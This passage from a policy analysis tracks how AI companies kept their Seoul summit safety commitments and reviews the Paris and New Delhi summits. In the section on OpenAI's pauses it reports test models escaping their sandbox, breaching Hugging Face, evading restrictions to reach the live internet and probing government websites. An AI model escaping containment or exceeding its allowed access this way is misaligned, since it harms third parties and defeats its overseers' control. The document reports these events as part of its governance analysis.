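The absences of Mistral and Z.ai are more serious than those of Inflection and 01.AI, because Mistral and Z.ai still build large general-purpose models that people worldwide download and run. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and 01.AI later gave up training the largest models.

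It is hard to tell whether signing made companies more likely to publish, because almost every developer of frontier models outside China signed, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with. A comparison is possible within China, where signing seems to have made no difference. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign. A company's home country predicts publication much better than its signature does. One reason may be that Chinese developers give priority to their own regulators and to a Chinese industry pledge, which Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all joined.

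Chinese developers also disclose little about individual models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine models had a result at or before launch. The 3.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because many of the releases predate Seoul, seven of the nine companies had promised nothing there, and minor variants count as much as flagships. The companies may also have run tests that they kept private.

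Companies that did not publish the safety frameworks they promised have faced very few consequences, and evidently can still take part in later events. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, with an F. In November 2026 it still joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, in which companies promise shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

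### What the frameworks contain

A company could keep the dated promise by publishing almost anything with the right title. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) went through the 12 frameworks to see which elements each contained. Most of these elements correspond to something in the Seoul text:

| What the signatories promised at Seoul | Element METR looked for | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
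|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protect unreleased models | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Reduce risks before release | Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Do not deploy if risks stay too high | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Do not develop if risks stay too high | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Assign responsibility | Accountability arrangements | 12 |

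The frameworks are weakest on the promises that could force a company to give up a product. All 12 describe safeguards, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. Cohere sets no conditions for stopping release or development. Amazon, Naver and xAI say when they would stop a release but not when they would stop development, and Magic and NVIDIA do the reverse. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) cover both release and development, and three of those six had written their policies before the summit.

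METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence about halting counts the same as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, the passages it relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

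Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most said they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often did not say who would decide.

The absolute numbers should be treated with some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier SaferAI proposal, so SaferAI is marking companies against its own idea of a good framework. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents to learn from, and a young field would score badly against their standards even if everyone in it were conscientious. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they measured written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than what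 companies do in practice.

A more useful figure is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from existing frameworks on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science, but they would have to be willing to let that person say no.

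The vagueness also affects whether anyone can check the promises. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to have frameworks, which may force more precision than the summit did.

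### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The first big argument over conduct concerned Google, which had one of the better frameworks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers and developers. It labelled the release "experimental" and opened it to free users within days. Google published no safety results at the time. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had tested the model and would publish a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, after the experimental stage.

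Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with little on dangerous capabilities. It added a fuller account on 28 April, which showed that the model's hacking ability had reached an early-warning level that Google DeepMind sets below its threshold for serious cyber risk. For about a month, a very large number of people could use the model while outsiders had no way to know this.

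In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. It also confirmed that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

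The letter is right about the spirit of the text, but Google has a strong defence on the wording. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did so. They promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those of their home governments, and Google's home government is in Washington. The promise of public transparency has no deadline and does not require a report for each model. The signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, but again without a date. (Google had made a more specific promise about reports on new releases to the White House in 2023, which gives its critics firmer ground.)

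At best, Google kept its promise in form only. A framework exists so that outsiders can see whether a model has come near a threshold, and that information is most useful when the model is released. Calling the product "experimental" was a poor excuse once anyone with a Google account could use it.

The criticism may have done some good. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report under its framework at the same time and gave AISI early access. Google could have been planning this anyway, but it had failed to do either in March.

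### Anthropic rewrites the promise to stop

Anthropic had made a stronger commitment to stopping than its competitors had. Under its 2023 policy, the company would pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic acted on the if-then structure at least once, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and misuse protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological and chemical weapons threshold. This took extra work and caused customers some inconvenience, but did not involve a pause.

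In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports and a public list of safety goals.

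Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its commitment. Its tests could often no longer show that a model was clearly safe, but they could not prove danger convincingly enough to persuade governments. Governments had also become less interested in regulating AI. The highest levels required security that could resist a determined state, which was probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company deserves some credit for changing the commitment openly, because weakening the definitions until it could meet them would have been easier to conceal.

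One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so its graders were unlikely to welcome the change, but they still gave Anthropic the highest mark of the nine companies. Chris Painter of METR took the revision as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models.

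Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on how you read the introduction to the text. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the introduction requires. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with uncontainable risks contains no exception for what competitors do, and a clause about evolving "approaches" is weak grounds for removing the central promise. The fairest rating is "dropped, with notice given." The change was less abrupt than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic had already written in the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The policy has also kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two further versions in April and another in May, with 3.4 the latest.

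Other companies had made similar moves, some of them earlier. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, though OpenAI said it would do so cautiously. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta has also weakened its commitment, having once stated flatly that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

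The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. Suppose two labs have models that are equally useful to a criminal hacker. If one lab releases its model without safeguards, the other protects hardly anybody by holding back, because the hacker will use the available model. The cautious lab loses revenue, and with it some of its influence over how the technology develops.

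There are two problems with this. If every lab's rules depend on the least careful lab, they will tend to sink to that lab's level, and each company judges for itself when the condition has been met. The argument also applies only to misuse by outsiders. A model that breaks out of a lab's test environment adds danger whatever competitors have done, so their conduct doesn't excuse a company's poor containment. This became a practical concern in summer 2026.

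### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that a different model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

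On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave details. It cites both the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

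The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer.

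| | August 2026 announcement | September 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened | Breach of Hugging Face in July; signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | An agent reached the live internet during training |
| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks; until 28 August for one large run | 11 days, counted from the incident |
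| Condition for resuming | Stricter security and monitoring of training | Proof that the gap had closed, plus further attempts to break the system |

The reason for the first pause is not entirely clear. The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards exist, and Fortune linked the pause to that rule. But Fortune also wrote that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, which is firmer than OpenAI's own "may meet". OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* says the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure. Yet OpenAI had told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

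Most likely, the accident came first and the framework gave OpenAI a rule to apply to it. A company whose models had just broken into another business would probably tighten its security even without a safety framework. But the framework may have changed how OpenAI treated Astra, which the company says was not involved in the breach. Without a rule about models that might be Critical, OpenAI could more easily have fixed the sandbox and carried on training.

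The September pause followed a containment failure and had little to do with the framework. OpenAI said that its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. When that proved false, the argument no longer held. Outside scrutiny added to the pressure. Transluce, an independent evaluator, had said that agents apparently from OpenAI tried unsuccessfully to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

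OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Under new arrangements described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The August pause is the closest any signatory has publicly come to acting on the promise to stop. OpenAI stopped, added safeguards, continued and released the model as GPT-6 Astra within weeks, roughly as the Seoul text envisages when a company can reduce the risk. But the company wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it, chose which work to suspend and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.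 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise in substance, although the pause was real and presumably expensive.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether companies have assigned people and resources to the commitments, as they promised at Seoul.

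Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. It told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By then the leading companies preferred to talk about "pacing" development, and had signed a joint letter on the subject. Earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. Nobody had defined what would start or end such a pause.

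OpenAI returned to the problem in a post that *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised on 1 December. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and proposed thresholds at which every lab would have to show that its safeguards worked before building more capable AI. It did not say where the first threshold should be or how a lab would meet the requirement.

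## Paris 2025: a declaration without the United States or the United Kingdom

The Seoul safety frameworks fell due at a summit that its French hosts had redesigned around other subjects. They renamed it the AI Action Summit and divided it into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became part of the trust track. A month beforehand, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, still described safety as a core component. (This is Ben Clifford of the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, and not the Matt Clifford who helped run Bletchley.)

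The Paris summit was also far bigger than Bletchley, which Britain had capped at about 100 people. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and had around 100 side events, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The size made agreement harder, but it suited President Macron, who wanted investors to see France as Europe's leader in AI. There was also a principled case for including more countries. In a speech published by the United Nations, the Secretary-General told the summit that most developing countries were "left out in the cold" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

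France's official press kit listed trusted AI among the priorities, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits" (AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*). But banners in the summit's main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as science fiction.

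### What happened to the Seoul deadline

According to CSIS, none of the companies that had met the deadline presented its framework at the event. They launched products and talked about innovation instead.

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company frameworks in hotels around Paris. The summit put discussion of Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report in a back room. In another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that the official programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had made the Seoul promise. Campos is hardly neutral, since he also worked on SaferAI's grading of the frameworks, but nobody seems to dispute this exclusion.

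No official body appears to have reviewed the frameworks, at the summit or afterwards. The closest thing to a review was a conference run by AISI and GovAI in November 2024, where companies gave detailed updates on their work. It took place three months before the deadline, so companies could present only plans, not results. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, relied on a tracker run by civil society groups, which found that six of the original 16 signatories had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Officials may have read the frameworks privately, but that would put no pressure on a company that had published nothing.

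A review would also have been awkward for the host, because Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Transformer complained that participants sat through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups.

The companies made the underlying mistake at Seoul, when they tied their deadline to an event that another government would run. That government had no obligation to put the subject on its agenda.

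### The statement and its signatories

The Paris statement is six short paragraphs long and sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It says that some members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI, that participants "have discussed" energy, and that all "recognize the need" to know more about AI and jobs, but it sets no deadlines for any of this.

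The declaration includes "safe" and "secure" in lists of desirable qualities, but the only specific risk its signatories promise to address is to "information integrity", which covers problems such as fake news and forged images. They "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The declaration contains no warning of catastrophic harm like the one in Bletchley's.

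EU governments began voting on the text on 5 February and finished the next evening, according to the Council of the EU. The version they received on 7 February is almost the same as the final one, but one sentence became weaker. It had said that the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they only take note of discussions in international forums. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had the job of mapping these areas and had met for seven months, according to its co-chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Probably at least one government objected to endorsing the group's work.

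The Canadian copy of the declaration lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, so a few signed late. China signed, though it had not signed the Seoul Declaration, and so did India, which co-chaired the summit.

Only 15 of the 58 countries on the Canadian list are new since Bletchley, among them Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. Of the rest, 22 had signed in 2023 and 21 are EU members that the EU had signed for at Bletchley. Six Bletchley signatories are missing from the list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four attracted almost no attention, and some of them may be among the late signers.

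### Why Washington and London refused

The United States gave no official reason for declining to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a Times report that Washington had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the Times was right, France met only the first condition, since the statement makes sustainability a priority and refers repeatedly to UN agreements. Critics blamed France for the omission of existential risk, but it may have been partly an American demand. Bouverot's remarks suggest, however, that France was already inclined to leave it out.

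Vice-President JD Vance's speech is the best evidence of the administration's thinking. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his four priorities as keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. He also criticised the EU's privacy and online content laws and, evidently referring to China, warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). He left before the next speech, by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

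A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister who had taken a question on the subject in the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word in a letter five months later. The letter gave no example of what Britain had wanted added. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

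Britain's complaint about security has some merit, because it had started the summit series over severe risks such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, which the statement does not mention. Its complaint about clarity is less convincing, because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed a declaration there that was just as vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

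Downing Street denied following the Trump administration's lead (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). But if the government had only wanted a stronger text, it could have signed this one and said so. It most likely wanted to stay close to Washington, and could easily defend refusing because the text was weak. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision as a way to keep working closely with American partners.

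### What the money produced

Governments, companies and charities launched a good deal at Paris besides the statement:

| Announcement | Sum | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI | $400 million at launch; target of $2.5 billion over five years | Target not due until 2030 |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | A forum rather than a fund | Impossible to tell |
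| ROOST, free online safety tools | More than $27 million for four years | Kept: two tools in use |
| Observatory on energy, AI and data centres | Part of the International Energy Agency's work | Kept: launched on the promised date |
| Investment in France | €109 billion | Impossible to tell |
| Investment in the EU | €200 billion | Impossible to tell |

Current AI is the platform that the statement describes as already launched. Governments, technology companies and charities set it up to pay for open data sets and other shared resources in fields such as health care and education, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of its backers. Its opening sum is 16% of the target, so most of the money still depends on future donors.

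France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union lead the Coalition for Sustainable AI. UNEP describes the coalition's purpose as "dialogue and ambitious collaborative initiatives", which doesn't commit it to any specific result. The International Energy Agency's director made a more specific commitment at the summit, saying that the energy observatory would open on 10 April 2025, and it did.

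ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) has the clearest record. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive (ROOST, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative*, 2025). ROOST promised to provide free software for finding child abuse material and other harmful content, which large platforms build for themselves and small ones often can't afford.

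Its first major tool, Osprey, lets a platform write rules that flag suspicious behaviour and then investigate the accounts involved. Discord built it for its own use and then gave it to ROOST, whose contributors turned it into a general product. By early 2026 it was processing more than 50 million events a day on services such as Bluesky (ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*), and Discord has since adopted the improved version. The second tool, Coop, sends flagged content to human reviewers and files reports of child abuse material with the American clearing house for such cases. A first version came out in February 2026 and a full one some months later. One company that adopted Coop estimates that it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*.

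The summit deserves only part of the credit for ROOST. It gave the project's backers a launch date and an audience, but Columbia University had incubated ROOST, and the backers would probably have launched it somewhere else without the summit.

The two largest sums are the hardest to assess. Macron's €109 billion was the total of private investors' plans for the next few years. Von der Leyen's €200 billion, though often described as a fund, was a €150 billion pledge by a group of more than 60 European companies and investors, plus €50 billion that the European Commission said it would add. Totals like these combine separate decisions by many investors, some of whom would have spent the money anyway. If one investor cancels a data centre, nobody has broken the headline promise. The announcements may well have helped France attract projects, but they included little about how anyone should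 develop or use AI.

### Did the wider agenda help?

Critics argue that France had inherited the only forum where the leading AI powers discussed the most dangerous systems, and used it to promote French industry. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement.

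Defenders reply that a club of rich countries with AI companies could not set norms for everyone else. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* praises the endorsement of the statement by countries such as South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria. But three of those four had already signed at Bletchley, so the case for Paris is stronger on attendance and institutions than on signatures. The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a safety focus but found that the summit had wasted its chance (*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*).

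In January, Dennis and colleagues set three tests for the Paris summit, which are useful because they predate the argument over it. They wanted it to secure the future of the summit series, get senior people from both the United States and China to take part, and check progress on earlier commitments. France announced India as the next host on the final day, but governments agreed on no permanent structure. Vance attended and China signed the declaration, though the United States did not. There was no visible effort at the summit to check progress on earlier commitments.

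The statement does badly on the five questions. Officials had settled nearly all of it before the summit, and it contains no dated promise that anyone could check or break. The United States lost very little by refusing to sign it, and a year later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. ROOST does well because it promised something specific, and anyone can check that the software exists by downloading it. Defenders are therefore right that a summit can produce useful institutions outside frontier AI safety. Critics are right about the Seoul frameworks. France would have lost little by holding an hour of public questions in front of heads of government, which would have made the missing documents embarrassing. But critics make too much of the wording, since Bletchley's stronger language had not bound anyone either.

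Work on severe risks continued on the sidelines of the summit. China, for instance, announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. But people seriously disagreed about whether the summits were still the right place for this work. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed splitting the summits in two. A small group of leading AI countries, with the main companies, would deal with the most advanced systems and set its agenda several years ahead. A larger group, invited mostly by the host, would discuss AI's public benefits. The 30 contributors included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and Chinese institutes.

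Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to bring Bletchley's goals back into the summits, because mixing them with development and inclusion would produce weak texts on every subject. He preferred separate channels for security, which the United States might accept more readily because they would require no broad regulation. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. None of these proposals took effect before the next summit, and India could choose its theme as freely as France had.

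## New Delhi 2026: a summit with a trade fair attached

The AI Impact Summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Leaders and ministers met there on the 18th and 19th, while the public toured an exhibition and companies launched products. Shanghai's annual AI conference already combined a fair with a forum, but no earlier summit in the series had done so on a similar scale.

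*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by NeGD, a division of India's IT ministry, reports about 600,000 in-person attendees and more than 900,000 views of the online streams. The attendance figure probably includes repeat visits, since AFP put the crowd in the tens of thousands. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers attended. The United States and China did not send their heads of state, and NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* noted that the dates fell on the Lunar New Year holiday.

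Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and some of the policymakers who spoke to Fortune felt the same. However, Casovan (2026), who works for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance specialists, wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that she heard more talk of cooperation than she had expected, almost a return to Bletchley. The event was large enough for attendees to leave with either impression. The fair also gave India a success to report, whatever the governments agreed.

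### The declaration and its signatories

The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, which India called *chakras*. Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative:

| Theme | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
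| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform, not yet named | Exchanging practical experience |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a workforce playbook | Preparing workers for AI |
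| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; an infrastructure playbook | AI that uses less energy |

The signatories "take note of" most of these initiatives and "recognize" the rest. The Asia Group describes the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access, but a government that takes note of a charter has not committed itself to anything. The full text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". It also does not mention any of the three earlier summits.

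DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) lists other gaps, including the lack of enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and any mechanism for dealing with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. It acknowledges that the earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding standards either. But Bletchley led to a scientific report with a deadline and a chair, and New Delhi's platforms have neither. An essay in a collection from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asks whether the Global AI Impact Commons will become one more well-meant international scheme that few people use. The Indian government did have material for it, having released six collections describing 170 uses of AI in fields such as health and farming.

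News reports gave several totals for the endorsements. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, held the text back for a day to "maximise the number", which then stood at just over 70 (The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*). On 21 February he announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so reports used both 86 and 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the final official figure of 91 on 24 February, made up of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

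The New Delhi declaration has more signatories than any other in the summit series, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not sign. South Africa, which signed in Paris, is also missing. The absence of Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, is awkward for a summit that India promoted as the first in the Global South.

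The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration. The American reversal is easy to explain, because the New Delhi text avoids what Washington reportedly objected to in Paris. It omits existential risk and the UN, and covers the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and natural resources. It also mentions respect for national sovereignty and laws. The United States signed without changing its policy. On 20 February, the day before India released the text, the White House official Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

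Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for refusing the Paris text. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance, and on security it does little more than acknowledge that AI systems' security matters. This strengthens the suspicion that in Paris Britain was mainly aligning itself with Washington.

The United States made its more substantial agreements with India directly. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies of chips and minerals. The two governments also pledged to favour growth over restriction when they regulate AI. This pledge is also a statement about norms, though its priorities differ from those of the Bletchley declaration.

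### What the AI companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced a separate set of promises by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Afterwards Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a group photograph. The Asia Group names 11 signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments, and the other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian developers. The list doesn't include any Chinese company or Mistral AI, although Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote speech.

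One of the companies' promises is to publish statistics on how people use AI, based on anonymised and aggregated data, either themselves or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). The ministry wants evidence of how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Only the companies have records of what millions of users ask their systems to do, so without these statistics governments have to rely on surveys.

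The other concerns languages. Companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings, according to the official wording in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The signatories keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. Most models work best in English, and researchers have found that safety training carries over poorly to languages with little training data, so better tests could expose safety failures as well as clumsy translations.

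Only the usage promise has a deadline, "by the next AI Summit". When the companies made it, nobody had set a date for that summit, and many people would have expected another February summit. Switzerland has since chosen June 2027, which gives the companies 16 months. As at Seoul, the deadline depends on another government's event. The Swiss government did not mention the New Delhi commitments in its August 2026 announcements.

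Reporting is loose too. Signatories are expected to describe their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme set up by the G7. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without auditing them.

The best-known signatories can keep the usage promise by continuing work they had already begun. Anthropic had been publishing its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, since February 2025. OpenAI had released a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that September, and Microsoft had started its own reports on the spread of AI. Companies such as Meta and the Indian developers seem to have had no comparable series, so their publications will be the better test of whether the New Delhi summit made a difference.

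A company could also meet the wording by publishing very little. Suppose it releases a single chart showing that 30% of conversations were about writing and 20% about programming. The data would be anonymised, aggregated and on time, but a labour ministry could do almost nothing with them. The ministry would need every company to report the same categories, broken down by country and occupation, often enough to show change, and the signatories promised none of this.

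The language promise is even harder to break, because it sets no number of languages, minimum quality or date. Some signatories were already doing this kind of work. OpenAI had published IndQA, test questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, in November 2025. During the summit, Anthropic announced tests relevant to India with local partners Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI.

Stuart Russell had condemned the Paris statement, but he told Fortune that having any commitments from New Delhi was "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome. Brakel has the stronger case, because seven of the signatories had promised at Seoul to set limits beyond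 which they would stop, and nobody in New Delhi publicly asked them about their progress.

### More than $200 billion in investment

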